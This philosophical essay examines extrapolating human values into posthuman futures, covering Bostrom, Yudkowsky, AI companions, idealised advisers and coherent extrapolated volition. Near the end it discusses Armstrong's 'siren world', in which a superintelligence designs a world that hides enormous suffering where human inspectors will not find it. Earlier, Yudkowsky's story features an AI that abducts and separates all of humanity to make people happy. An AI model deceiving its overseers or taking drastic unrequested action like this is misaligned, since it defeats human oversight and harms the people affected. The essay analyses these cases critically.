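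*Letter from Utopia* is a good test of the complaint. Several of the best moments Bostrom lists involve other people: love, the triumph with friends, and the conversation on the terrace. Bostrom then calls for three transformations, which are to secure life against ageing and disease, expand cognition, and elevate well-being. All three improve a single person, so relationships are part of his evidence but mostly absent from his conclusion.

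He could reply that better individuals would make better friends. Longer lives give people more time together, and a more perceptive husband might notice that his wife dislikes camping. But improving one person can also damage a relationship. If a woman can follow twenty conversations at once and her brother can't, she may find talking with him over lunch slow. Their relationship depends on how they fit together, so nobody could find the problem by examining her traits alone.

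Ngo also worries that material progress makes social life worse. In his view, people who spend less time getting what they need can be more individualistic and have more time to compete for status. He gives no data for this, but the mechanism is plausible. Neighbours who share a well have to talk to each other, and piped water removes that need. People in a future with no material needs might therefore have to deliberately create other reasons to talk to each other.

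### Love and made-to-order partners

In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky starts from a chat room remark that living in a volcano lair with catgirls would probably be a vast improvement for most of humanity. He treats this as a minimum standard, and says that anyone whose grand vision of the future is less fun should choose the volcano instead. But he objects to the catgirls, by which he means romantic partners who have no experiences of their own.

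Yudkowsky thinks love may be the most complicated thing people do. It can combine being kind to friends and relatives, negotiating with allies, and outwitting rivals. It also ties one mind to another through sympathy, so that one person winces when the other does. Replacing the other person with something that has no mind would turn love into a single-player game and make human life simpler. He fears that eliminating just one major value like this could collapse existence into "sterile simplicity".

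Complexity alone is a weak reason to keep something. A bitter divorce can also involve negotiation and rivalry between people who know each other very well, and nobody wants to preserve divorces because they are complicated. One commenter pointed out that a made-to-order partner needn't be simple. A chess computer, for example, feels nothing but still plays to win, and the world's best player might reasonably prefer games against it to games against people.

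Yudkowsky gave a better argument in the comments. Someone who sympathises with a partner who has no feelings is either deceiving himself or has changed what he values. He also loses the chance to extend sympathy further, for example through a telepathic bond. Love is partly a response to another person's feelings, so extending it requires a partner who has feelings. A chess player doesn't need the opponent to enjoy the game, but a man who wants his wife to be happy can't get that from an unfeeling partner, however cleverly it behaves.

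He accepts that present arrangements need improvement. Men and women differ on average in what they want from each other, so they can't all find ideal partners among the people who exist. He would bet that a few small psychological changes in both sexes could remove 90% of the needless frustration for large parts of the population, though the figure is only a guess. People would still love somebody who isn't tailored to their desires. He admits he can't show why his wish for men and women to stay together should bind people who don't share it.

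The essay includes a warning about correcting problems too thoroughly. A friend told Yudkowsky that he wanted to spend a million years having sex with catgirls. Yudkowsky said he would get bored, and the friend replied that he would modify his brain so that he didn't. A couple of years later, the friend no longer wanted the million years. Had he carried out his plan, he would have removed the boredom that could have shown him he had extended the wrong desire.

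### A perfect match without consent

Yudkowsky also wrote a short story in which the made-to-order partners do have feelings. Stephen Grass wakes up on Mars in a rejuvenated body, next to the most beautiful woman he has ever met. A withered figure explains that it is an artificial intelligence whose maker wanted it to make people happy and gave it 107 precautions to follow. It has concluded that men and women would be happier with other partners than with each other. Since its maker also made sure it would never want to tamper with human minds, it has moved all the men to Mars, sent all the women somewhere far away, and created new partners for both. The woman next to Stephen, created five minutes earlier, is conscious and appalled by what has happened. Stephen has a wife, Helen, and a daughter, and it will take him decades to reach them.

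Stephen whispers Helen's name and vomits, even though the new woman is meant to suit him better than Helen in every respect. He loves Helen herself, not only her qualities, so a woman with better qualities doesn't replace her. The machine could have extended his love for Helen by giving them more time together or helping them understand each other.

The story changes too many things at once to show that made-to-order partners are bad. The machine abducts everybody, breaks up marriages and separates parents from their children, all of which would be horrifying even if the partners were a wonderful idea. A more informative case would be a childless widower who asks for such a partner, with the partner free to leave. Readers would probably object much less to that. The story is also fiction, so its figure of 89.8% of humanity asking for the machine's death shows only what Yudkowsky expected.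 One reader thought the arrangement didn't sound so bad, because trying to get back to the women would give the men something worthwhile to do.

The widower's case still leaves a problem for the partner. In a later discussion of AI companions, a commenter asked whether it is a form of slavery to create a conscious being whose core motivation is to date a particular person. The partner's freedom to leave only partly answers this if her designer has made sure she will never want to. Parents also shape what their children want, but they don't usually decide whom their children will love.

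### Whether an AI could be a real friend

That discussion followed Matthew Barnett's essay *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Barnett was answering people who think humans will mostly compete with each other for status once material scarcity ends. He expects AIs to become real friends, partners and rivals, and possibly to make up the vast majority of people's social connections.

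He asks readers to imagine learning that their closest friend has always been a robot. He suspects most people would be very confused but would still care about the friend, because the shared memories and emotional connection would remain. He thinks the present limits of AI companions, such as poor long-term memory, are temporary. Since developers can train AIs to be patient, funny and empathetic, he expects them to make better friends than humans in practically every way.

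The robot example suggests that people care little about what a friend is made of, but it is weaker evidence about whether they care what the friend feels. Another commenter compared an AI companion to a psychopath who has only simulated affection, and said that learning this would undermine every part of the friendship. The two examples are compatible, because people might accept a silicon friend who really likes them and reject a human friend who never did.

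The same commenter returned to the question of allies with the case of someone who has angered an authoritarian government and needs somewhere to hide. She might trust a human friend of many years, because she has a fair idea of what makes another human kind. She would have less reason to trust an AI that had been just as kind, since an update could change it overnight with no outward sign. This problem of reliability would remain even if the AI had feelings. It would matter less in a future without such governments, although, as with the drive to the hospital, people may still want to know that a friend would have helped.

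A different objection is that AI friends would be too pliable and have no lives of their own. Their makers could train them to seem more independent, but they would then only be doing what their users perceive as independence. On the most demanding version of this view, company requires a peer, someone separate from oneself with an unlimited capacity to surprise and some authority over their own future.

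Barnett replied that many people want authentic friendships and will demand AIs that are independent in the same functional sense as humans. The critic answered that people already get authentic friends from other humans, and that it isn't clear how a company would train for real independence. An independent friend can also decide that it doesn't like the customer, and few companies would want to sell that. But people do pay for cats, which are also independent, so there might still be a market for such AIs.

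AIs might become independent friends more easily if nobody made them for friendship. A woman could repair bridges with one for ten years, argue with it about steel, and gradually become fond of it. It wouldn't have formed its opinions about steel to please her. A useful test of any companion's independence would be what it does when its friend will never find out, because an AI that only pretends to be independent has no reason to keep pretending then.

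### Grief and jealousy

Emotions are harder to extend than friendships. According to Shores's (2009) summary of Bostrom, emotion is the hardest posthuman capacity to specify because the emotional states people value vary so much in kind. Some cases are still clear. A suicidally depressed person, for example, would be better off with different brain chemistry.

Grief is a less clear case, because a future could reduce it either by preventing the deaths of loved ones or by removing people's capacity to mind them. *Letter from Utopia* mostly describes the first. The future self's example of tragedy is a snowman that melts in spring, so people there can presumably still be sad, but have much less to be sad about.

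Suppose instead that people still die and a treatment removes grief. A widow takes it and returns to work that afternoon. She has avoided much pain, but her friends may wonder what her husband meant to her. She could answer that she remembers him with pleasure every day, which isn't obviously incompatible with love. But if she also wishes he were alive, she still has at least part of grief, because her wish can't be fulfilled. A treatment that also removed this wish would change her love for him much more than one that only spared her months of being unable to eat or sleep.

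The treatment might also affect how she behaves toward other people. Yudkowsky's *Sympathetic Minds* opens with mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. The essay distinguishes empathy, which is predicting other minds by putting oneself in their place, from sympathy, which is feeling what one believes a friend feels. If people understand grief by using their own capacity for it, the widow may no longer understand a friend whose son has died.

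The link between having feelings and caring about other people's is disputed. *Against empathy-by-default* criticises the idea that mammals get empathy as a side effect of how their brains work, because somebody else's happiness resembles their own. It argues that brains can attach completely different feelings to situations that are alike in some ways. If so, a designer can't assume that a being with rich emotions will share anybody else's, and would need to address sympathy separately.

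Someone who couldn't share a widow's grief might still help her. Center for Healthy Minds' *Feeling the Happiness* (2015) reports that feeling other people's happiness, and not their pain, predicts helpful behaviour. This is some evidence for the claim, but the people in that research could presumably feel pain themselves, so we can infer little from it about those who never could. The widow may also want someone to be sad with more than she wants practical help.

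Jealousy is a better candidate for removal. It responds to the threat of losing a lover to someone else, and evolutionary psychologists trace part of it to men's uncertainty about which children are theirs. DNA tests can now settle paternity, but men still get jealous. An emotion can persist after its original reason is gone, so it makes sense to ask whether people have another reason to keep it.

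The wish to keep someone seems separable from the wish to control them. A woman can want her husband to stay without wanting to read his messages. People who reject monogamy also use the word "compersion" for joy in a lover's pleasure with another partner, which is much easier to combine with love than with jealousy. Jealousy also leads to a lot of violence. Removing it would therefore probably be a much smaller loss than removing grief, though some people see jealousy as proof of love, and couples who value exclusiveness might miss having a partner who could feel jealous.

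In either case, "remove jealousy" could describe a very complicated change. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Changing Emotions* with the phrase "change sex". Swapping a man's Y chromosome for an X wouldn't give him a female brain, because his neurons have already developed in a male pattern. There isn't even a female genetic version of him, because some of the genes that helped build his personality have no counterpart on the X. Yudkowsky concludes that creating new emotions is desirable, but that people should do it slowly and conservatively, preferably with superintelligent help. Deleting an old emotion may be just as delicate. Bostrom's future self warns that "all emotions have a function", and the brain might use much of the same machinery to grieve for a dead husband as to miss one who is away for a week.

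### When more stops being better

A trend in familiar conditions may not continue in unfamiliar ones. A bath gets more pleasant as it warms from 20°C to 38°C, but at 60°C it scalds. The same could happen with love or joy, and we might not be able to predict it from present experience.

Suppose people have experienced some good thing in amounts from 0 to 10. The table compares three invented ways its value might depend on the amount *x*.

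| Amount | Value keeps rising: *x* | Value levels off: 50(1 − e^(−*x*/50)) | Value turns down: *x* − *x*²/200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 43.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | −4,000 |

Up to 10, the three columns differ by less than one point, and nobody remembers their best moments accurately enough to choose between them. At 1,000, one column predicts something wonderful, another something only five times as good as the best experience so far, and the third a disaster. Carlsmith's worry that human values may be too small corresponds to the column that levels off.

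Sympathy shows how a good thing could turn bad. Imagine two friends who each feel a share *s* of the other's mood in addition to their own. If *a* and *b* are the moods that they would have alone, their actual moods are

*A* = *a* + *sB* and *B* = *b* + *sA*,

so *A* = (*a* + *sb*)/(1 − *s*²). Suppose one friend has good news worth 1, and nothing has happened to the other. If *s* is 0.5, their moods are about 1.3 and 0.7, which is a nice evening. If *s* is 0.9, they are about 5.3 and 4.7. But bad news gets the same amplification, so a lost umbrella could ruin their month. In a group of 101 friends who all share each other's moods equally, the moods settle down only if *s* is below 1%.

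Real sympathy doesn't work like this, partly because people get tired and change the subject. Anyone who extended sympathy through a direct connection between minds might unknowingly remove those limits. Ngo lists such connections among the ways relationships could improve, but is unsure how far people should take them, since people might eventually merge into larger minds. Merging completely would remove all secrets between two people, but it would also leave neither of them with a separate person to love.

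Knowing why a trend exists gives us a reason to expect a limit in one place and not in another. People who know that a warm bath feels good because it keeps the body near its normal temperature can predict that 60°C will hurt, even if they have never tried it. Likewise, if honest criticism from a friend is valuable because it reveals mistakes, it should become less valuable once there are few mistakes left. This is the main reason to ask what a value responds to, even though the answer will often be uncertain.

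Some present values could not be extended because nobody would still hold them. Barnett expects people to move their minds onto computers, enlarge them, and copy themselves into "clans". He finds it absurd to think they would still be preoccupied with today's social activities. A woman with 400 copies of herself may not want friends in our sense, and if she doesn't, we can learn little from our own friendships about what would be good for her. Extending present values works best for beings who still have something like human attachments, so it is more useful for the early stages of a posthuman future than for later ones.

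### Choosing what to extend

Extrapolation also seems to assume part of its own conclusion, because it starts from a judgment about which parts of present life are good. In Valhalla, the Norse heaven, warriors fight all day, then recover from their wounds and feast together in the evening. Norse poets took the best moments of a warrior's life, removed permanent death, and extended the rest. A modern reader who removes the fighting and extends the feasts follows the same steps but disagrees about which part was good.

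In Yudkowsky's *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, one speaker is amazed that evolution happened to produce things as important as beauty and altruism. The other replies that they seem important to him because evolution gave him a mind that values them. When the first speaker defends altruism by saying that it gives life a higher meaning, the second says that he has only appealed to slightly different values. Yudkowsky thinks no argument would persuade "a ghost of perfect emptiness", a mind that starts with no values.

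If that is right, extrapolation can't prove to everybody that companionship is better than fighting. But people who want to know what would be good already have some values, and extrapolation can still correct their beliefs about what they value. A man who thinks he values protecting his friends might imagine a world where they are safe and feel relieved. Another might feel useless, and realise that he wanted them to need him. Neither had to know this in advance, so the result isn't just a restatement of what they already believed.

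People could also check how much the result depends on the starting point by having different people extend the same value separately. If a soldier, a nun and a chess player all kept the companionship and dropped the danger, their agreement would be some evidence that the choice didn't come from one way of life. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, relies on this kind of agreement. The check is weaker if all three grew up in the same century, so it would be better to include a Viking, who might not count someone as a friend unless they had fought side by side.

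## Whose preferences count when the chooser would change

A decision can change a person so much that she disagrees with her earlier self, just as a Viking and a nun may disagree about friendship because they have led different lives. Suppose a surgeon offers a woman a new emotion that she doesn't want now but would be very glad of afterwards. She could go by what she wants today or by what she would want after the operation. She could also try to work out what a better-informed and more rational version of herself would want, which may differ from both.

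### Judges who have lived both lives

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both clearly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. Philosophers call these people competent judges. Mill thought they would rather be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool. The fool may disagree, but Mill argued that he knows only his own side of the question, while Socrates knows both.

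The fool can fairly complain that Socrates doesn't know what a fool's pleasures are like for a fool. Socrates has eaten good dinners and dozed in the sun, but always with his own mind, so he can't know how it feels to do these things without ever wondering about justice.

Mill also required his judges to be equally able to enjoy both pleasures. Plenty of people can enjoy both chess and beer, and a healthy woman of 170 with an ordinary human mind could probably compare long and short lives well. But if what makes a life posthuman is a different kind of mind, nobody can live both that life and a human one with the same mind. A posthuman who used to be human would remember being human, but such memories can be wrong, as the dialysis patients' memories of being healthy seem to have been.

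A story on the website Reducing Suffering shows how badly such a judge could go wrong. The narrator, writing in 2120, is an "em", a human mind running on a computer. He remembers building huge towers out of blocks as a child and playing an old-fashioned instrument in a simulated Carnegie Hall. Companies have since altered copies of their most industrious workers' brains and kept the most productive copies. He now thinks that his games and music were a waste of time and that economic productivity is the goal of life. He isn't particularly happy and doesn't think that matters. He writes that humans would understand if they could feel what he feels. In a later entry, he reports that one altered brain sent out screaming signals, and that his team studied it for a few minutes and then shut it down.

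The narrator has lived both lives, but he can no longer enjoy the music, so he fails Mill's second requirement. He is also one of the successes, and most of the ems who might have complained about their modifications are no longer around. The essay uses his first entry to encourage sympathy for strange minds and his second to argue that this sympathy shouldn't override some values, such as avoiding severe suffering.

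The woman with the surgeon might become a better judge than the em, because her operation adds an emotion and removes nothing. *Transhumanist Values* makes a related point about identity, that a person can probably survive larger changes if they add capacities than if they remove them. But additions can spoil old pleasures. A woman who trains as a wine taster may find she can't stand the cheap red she loved as a student. Although she now knows far more about wine, she can no longer judge how good it was to drink that red back then.

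### An adviser with full information

If no real person qualifies as a judge, philosophers can still imagine one. The obvious candidate is the person herself with full information, but this informed version may not want what would be good for the actual person. The pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to go to the cinema. It would be good for her to look up when the film starts, but a fully informed version of her has no desire to look it up because she already knows.

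The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed version of a person as an adviser. On Railton's account, a person's good is what that person would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The adviser has no need to check when the film starts, because he already knows, but he wants the actual person to check.

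David Lewis's 1989 definition of value also uses a want about a want. Something is a value for a person only if, when thinking clearly and knowing the thing at first hand, she would want it and want to have that want. If a smoker badly wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't, the cigarette isn't a value for him unless clear thinking would change that wish. Lewis's test doesn't automatically favour either version of the woman with the surgeon, because today she isn't acquainted with the emotion, and once the operation has acquainted her with it, she may not be able to think clearly about it.

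In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom uses Lewis's definition to argue that wanting posthuman goods needn't mean giving up human values. A person today might want to want some posthuman good if she understood it properly. If so, it is already a value for her, although she can't appreciate it yet. In the same way, a boy who has never heard of chess may already be someone who would love it. Bostrom concludes that some of our own ideals may be impossible to realize in any life that human biology allows.

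The word "may" matters here because Lewis's definition gives a test without saying who would pass it. If the woman would want to keep her present range of emotions after becoming perfectly acquainted with the new one, the definition counts against the operation as strongly as it would otherwise count for it. Bostrom has shown that posthuman goods could be values for us. That is a decent reason to explore them, but a much weaker reason to expect that we would choose them. *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (Vaccari 2019) identifies the claim that posthumanity would be better than present humanity as central to the case for directing our own evolution, and finds Bostrom's defence of it badly deficient.

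Bostrom also admits that some posthumans may differ too much from us to be the same people. He compares this to the Christian idea that souls lose many of their bodily attributes before they enter heaven, which makes sceptics doubt that the same person arrives. He replies that people care about more than their own survival, and may want future people to be posthuman because those lives would be more worthwhile. That preference is reasonable, but it is now about the lives of other people, who will have preferences of their own.

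### Whether the adviser could do the job

crazy88 and a co-author summarise four objections to such advisers that the philosopher David Sobel raised in 1994. One is that each person has too many of them. A woman's outlook at 20 differs from her outlook at 70, so the idealised versions of her at those ages may differ too. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, and combining them requires some way to weigh their opinions against each other.

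Two more objections concern how the adviser would learn what each life is like. Sobel argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. Somebody who has spent forty years as a hermit won't experience forty years of parties as a lifelong host does. The adviser would therefore have to live one life, forget it, live the next, and get all her memories back at the end. But if she suddenly remembers forty years of silence alongside forty years of parties, remembering the silence may be very unlike having lived in it. The process might also drive her mad. If we assume that she stays sane through thousands of lives, she may no longer resemble the woman she is supposed to advise.

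Sobel's last objection is that an adviser who has known far better lives might think the ordinary woman would be better off dead, much as people might despair of their own lives after severe brain damage. One commenter suspected that the adviser would think this because a loss typically feels about 2 to 2.5 times as large as an equal gain. If an ordinary life is worth 60, it is a gain of 60 compared with nothing, but to an adviser used to a life worth 100, it is a loss of 40 that might feel like −80 or worse. The commenter proposed that the adviser judge outcomes without comparing them with her own position. Another commenter thought the adviser would recommend raising the woman to the adviser's level, which is kinder advice but assumes that the woman wants that change.

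The article responds by replacing the single adviser with a parliament of many versions of the person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, who vote and trade with each other. No member has to live every life, so none needs amnesia. But no member can compare all the lives either, and if most possible lives would drive the person mad, members chosen at random might well be mad too. crazy88 and the co-author think a method can tolerate some errors of this kind if its purpose is to help find out what someone values. Railton's account has less room for error because it is meant to define what is good for a person.

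The philosopher Connie Rosati asked in 1995 why anyone should listen to the adviser, even if she existed and was perfectly sane. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose the adviser tells a devoted cellist to give up music and breed beetles. The cellist can't understand the reason, because she would need to have lived a thousand other lives to see it. The adviser started out as her and came to love beetles, but the cellist still doesn't care about them. The adviser could give only advice she can explain, but then much of her extra experience would be useless.

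Rosati also thinks that accounts like Railton's identify a person with her current motives, and so deal poorly with questions about what kind of person to be. A lazy man may have an ideal of himself as hard-working that conflicts with nearly everything he feels like doing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by treating such ideals as part of a person's motives. The adviser can then consider the man's admiration for hard work as well as his desire to be idle, but she still has to decide which should take priority.

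### A brain the size of a galaxy

In 2021, Carlsmith extended the problem by imagining a version of himself with a brain as large as a galaxy, since full information would never fit in a human one. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines compute something humans have no concept for, which galaxy Joe describes as kind of like happiness, but probably not conscious. He warns Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously bad mistake. By assumption, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. Carlsmith wonders whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has simply turned into an alien.

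If galaxy Joe had started out as an ant whose mind was enlarged until it understood everything, it would be strange to defer to him about what the ant had really valued. Humans have more developed views than ants do about how they want to grow, so their enlarged versions may have a better claim to speak for them, though it isn't clear how much better.

The main difficulty Carlsmith raises is how to choose the process that turns a person into her idealised self. Suppose an altruist learns that a novel with no false statements or logical errors turns its readers into egoists. Her idealised self will call the change an insight if the process includes reading the novel, and brainwashing if it doesn't. Full information doesn't settle the matter, because she can know exactly what the book would do to her and still not know whether to trust the result.

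Someone choosing a process for idealising her preferences could let her present attitudes decide which one to use, but these may conflict or be mistaken. She could ask what process her idealised self would choose, but she needs a process to find out who that self is. Requiring the idealised self to approve of the process that produced her doesn't help much either, because a skilful brainwasher could instil that approval.

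Carlsmith ends up treating such selves as possible advisers. A person can trust some more than others, but none has authority until she gives it. He trusts a fairly ordinary "ghost" of himself, who can travel anywhere and see how other people live, more readily than he trusts galaxy Joe. He says he hasn't worked all of this out.

The different processes might still agree. Even if they don't, Carlsmith thinks nearly all of his plausible idealised selves would reject some things, such as devoting his life to eating bricks. Agreement on what to reject seems easier to get than agreement on the best life. One reader of the essay suggested letting a slightly improved self choose the next improvement, which Carlsmith found reasonable, at least as a rule of thumb.

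Another reader discussed whether people should bet that the processes will agree. The argument for betting is that people who ignore the processes will miss something if the processes agree, while people who follow them lose nothing if the processes disagree, since every outcome is then equally acceptable. The reader objected that this is true only for people who don't yet know what they want. A father who is certain he loves his daughter could lose a great deal by submitting to a process that might make him stop loving her. This seems right, and it also means that confident people will have less reason to consult advisers than unsure people, even if their confidence is unjustified.

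### Extrapolating everybody at once

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to apply idealised preference to all of humanity. He wanted a starting instruction for a superintelligent AI that wouldn't require its programmers to list everything people value. In his first example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish for under the following conditions.

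| Clause | What it does | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We knew more | Corrects factual mistakes | Fred asks for box B |
| Thought faster | Adds time and intelligence | After another week's thought, someone finds a much simpler contraption for getting a banana |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Reduces motives that people reject in themselves | Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less |
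| Had grown up farther together | Lets people influence each other as they develop | Nobody develops alone in a padded cell |
| The extrapolation converges | Leaves options open where humanity's development is unpredictable | The AI waits for people to decide |
| Our wishes cohere | Looks for strong agreement without strong opposition | A strong, clear preference of 10% may outweigh a minor, muddled one of 60% |
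| Extrapolated as we wish | Lets people choose which of their desires to include | Fred may want his hatred left out |
| Interpreted as we wish | Lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself | People may prefer a different method, or none |

Yudkowsky also names three ways an extrapolated wish can be unreliable. It has "spread" if it is hard to predict, "muddle" if it contradicts itself, and "distance" if it would be hard to explain to the person today. The wishes of posthumans will often be very distant. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

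So a distant self should be able to warn people more easily than tell them what to do. This makes sense when waiting keeps the options open, but less sense for someone who will die unless she changes. Yudkowsky became unsure about these rules within two days of writing them. He decided they might not belong in the starting procedure, because they could make it too hard for people to agree on better rules.

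Any starting procedure has to begin with some definition of a person's volition. Yudkowsky concedes that different satisfactory definitions might lead either to the same final definition or to different ones, each acceptable by its own standard. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game ends. If their surroundings gave them these interests, then what they learn first during the extrapolation may affect what they want at the end.

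People might also still disagree after ideal reflection. Adler (2016) points out in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* that accounts based on the preferences of a community of idealised advisers then need a way to combine their rankings. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a later version of Yudkowsky's proposal, in which extrapolated delegates representing billions of humans negotiate and vote on what the AI will do.

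The voting rule can decide the result. Suppose three of five delegates give a human future a score of 6 and a posthuman future a 5, and the other two give them 0 and 10. The human future wins a majority vote 3 to 2, but the posthuman future wins 35 to 18 if we add up the scores. Negotiation might help, because some people could change while others stayed as they are. But the delegates would still need a rule for cases where everybody has to share one world, and they may disagree about the rule for the same reasons they disagree about the future.

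Reducing Suffering asks why coherent extrapolated volition takes all humans, and only humans, as its standard. The essay notes that part of Yudkowsky's answer is practical, since everyone alive today is an obvious group on which people could agree. The posthumans who would live in the resulting world are not represented at the start, and their interests count only if the extrapolated humans decide to take them into account.

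### Weighing two selves against each other

The woman with the surgeon might decide that she can't reconstruct an ideal adviser and instead ask how to weigh her present wishes against her later ones. Suppose she and her posthuman self would score the two lives as follows.

| | Human life | Posthuman life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present self | 10 | 4 |
| Later self | 2 | 10 |

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew argues that people should combine the values of their different selves in a weighted average. Let *w* be the weight on the present self and 1 − *w* the weight on the later one. The human life is then worth 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*, and the posthuman life is worth 4*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 6*w*. The change wins if

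10 − 6*w* > 2 + 8*w*, so *w* < 4/7.

With equal weights, the posthuman life scores higher, 7 to 6. She should refuse if she gives her present self more than about 57% of the weight.

The two selves may not be using the same scale, so these numbers are less informative than they look. If a point from the later self means only half as much as a point from the present self, the later scores become 1 and 5. The change then wins only if *w* is below 0.4, so with equal weights she should stay human, even though neither self ranks the lives differently than before. crazy88 and the co-author note that comparing a person's scores at different times raises the same difficulty as comparing the scores of different people.

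She could try to fix the scale with something both selves know. For example, each self could say how many days of toothache she would accept to get the life she prefers. But comparing the toothaches raises the same problem, since a posthuman may barely notice pain or find it much worse than we do. The method should work tolerably well for someone deciding whether to move to Norway, because her nervous system will stay the same.

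The table also includes a 2 for the woman's human life, given by a posthuman self who will never exist if she stays human. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist discussed choices that shape preferences, such as whether to marry, for a person who would prefer to be single if she married and to be married if she stayed single. He argued that how you would have felt about a life if you had not led it is irrelevant to what is prudent.

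Applying this idea to the woman means replacing the 2 with a score from the older human she would become if she didn't change. If that older self also gives the human life 10, staying human is worth 10 whatever the weights are, while changing is still worth 10 − 6*w*. She should then refuse as long as her present opinion has any weight. But the scale need not stop at 10. If her posthuman self gave the posthuman life 20, changing would be better whenever *w* was below 5/8. So the answer depends at least as much on which selves she includes as on how she weighs them.

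Giving all the weight to the present self doesn't require refusing every change, because people often want their wants to change. The philosopher Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire a value they don't fully have yet. For example, a student may take a course in classical music because she suspects there is something in it worth loving, though she can't yet say what. She hopes to finish the course with a better reason for listening than she had at the start.

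The student doesn't have to choose between her earlier and later preferences, because she is already trying to become the person who has the later ones. She also gets evidence along the way and can drop out if the music still bores her in March. The woman could do something similar if the new emotion came on slowly and she had to practise it. If she acquired it in a single operation, she would have no chance to notice that she was learning to love the wrong thing. Some people don't want to acquire the emotion, so Callard's account gives them no reason to begin.

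### When later approval counts for nothing

Suppose a pill makes people approve of whatever happens to them next. A man takes it, loses a leg, and says it was the best thing that ever happened to him. He would have been just as enthusiastic about keeping the leg, so we can't learn from his approval which outcome was better. Later approval is evidence that a change was good only if the person would have been less likely to approve of a worse one.

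Adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the options they have, are a milder and much more common problem. Jon Elster's book about them, *Sour Grapes* (1983), takes its title from the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A woman whose parents kept her out of school may say she never wanted to read. If someone offers her lessons and she still isn't interested after a few weeks, her preference deserves more weight. If the dialysis patients adapted, their moods changed but their preferences didn't, since they still thought health would be better.

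Carlsmith considers testing for illegitimate persuasion by asking whether the same method would have worked for any conclusion. The pill fails this test. Love of a home town probably fails too, since people who love theirs would probably have loved another if they had grown up there, yet few of them think their love is worthless. The novel that creates egoists passes, because it works through what it says. So the test is useful for identifying the pill, but it can't be the only test.

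Approving of a life can also make it better without being evidence that the life was worth choosing. If the man with the pill has to wash dishes for a living, he is better off enjoying it. But the benefit seems to come mostly from the enjoyment. The em in the story approves of his life but feels rather little, so it is less obvious that his approval does him any good.

The same question arises in reverse with dementia. Suppose a retired professor with dementia spends her afternoons happily listening to one song, and her younger self would have hated the idea. Some philosophers think her earlier values can't bear on her interests now. Most people would at least let her enjoy the song. But nobody would give a healthy professor dementia because she would be content afterwards. The later self's preferences can therefore matter a great deal for how to treat her once she exists, but much less for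 whether to bring her about. Similarly, a society that already contained posthumans would have to take their wishes seriously, even if creating them had been a mistake.

Before they trust the first volunteers, researchers could take away the volunteers' sense of smell for a week to check whether the surgeon's new emotion works like the pill. Volunteers who complain that dinner tastes of nothing can still disapprove of things, so their praise for the emotion should count for more than praise from volunteers who are delighted with dinner, which should count for very little.

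A heroin addict would pass that test, since he can complain about other things and still approve of heroin. So the researchers should also switch the emotion off for several months, wait until any craving has gone, and then ask the volunteers whether they want it back. A volunteer who says yes then is choosing with much the same mind she had before the operation, but now with some idea of what she is choosing.

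## How an attractive future can miss most of the value

Volunteers who come to love a new emotion may do so because the emotion changed what they approve of. Approval can also mislead people whose minds stay the same if they compare many possible futures and pick the one they like best.

### Picking the best-looking future

Suppose a judge scores 100 possible futures. Their true values average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Her scores are right on average, but each includes an error that also has a standard deviation of 10. The future with the highest score will score about 85 on average, but its true value will be only about 68, because it probably came first partly through a lucky error. If true values and errors are independent and follow bell curves, the expected true value *V* of a future with score *S* is

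E(*V* | *S*) = 50 + ½(*S* − 50).

The judge will be disappointed, but 68 is still much better than 50, and she would do better still by comparing more futures.

This stops being true if some futures look better than they are. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an evil superintelligence that has to show people possible worlds and then faithfully create the one they approve. Since it can do harm only through the worlds it chooses to show, it designs a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides enormous suffering where no human inspector will find it.

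Armstrong thinks he could fall for a world that looked wrong and scary at first but hinted at something worth exploring. The longer he looked, the better he would seem to understand his own values, and he would find an answer to every doubt. So someone who slowly comes to like a strange world, as Yudkowsky did with secret science, may be learning something or being misled.

The argument doesn't depend on the evil AI, because if siren worlds are possible, a thorough enough search will find them even if nobody put them there. Suppose one future in a million is a siren world that outscores every ordinary future but has a true value of −1,000. The judge from the first example then performs as follows.

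| Futures compared | True value of the best-looking ordinary future | Chance of at least one siren world | Average true value of her choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 68 | 0.01% | 68 |
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.1% | 72 |
| 10,000 | 77 | 1% | 67 |
| 1,000,000 | 84 | 63% | about −600 |

She should look at one or two thousand futures and then stop.

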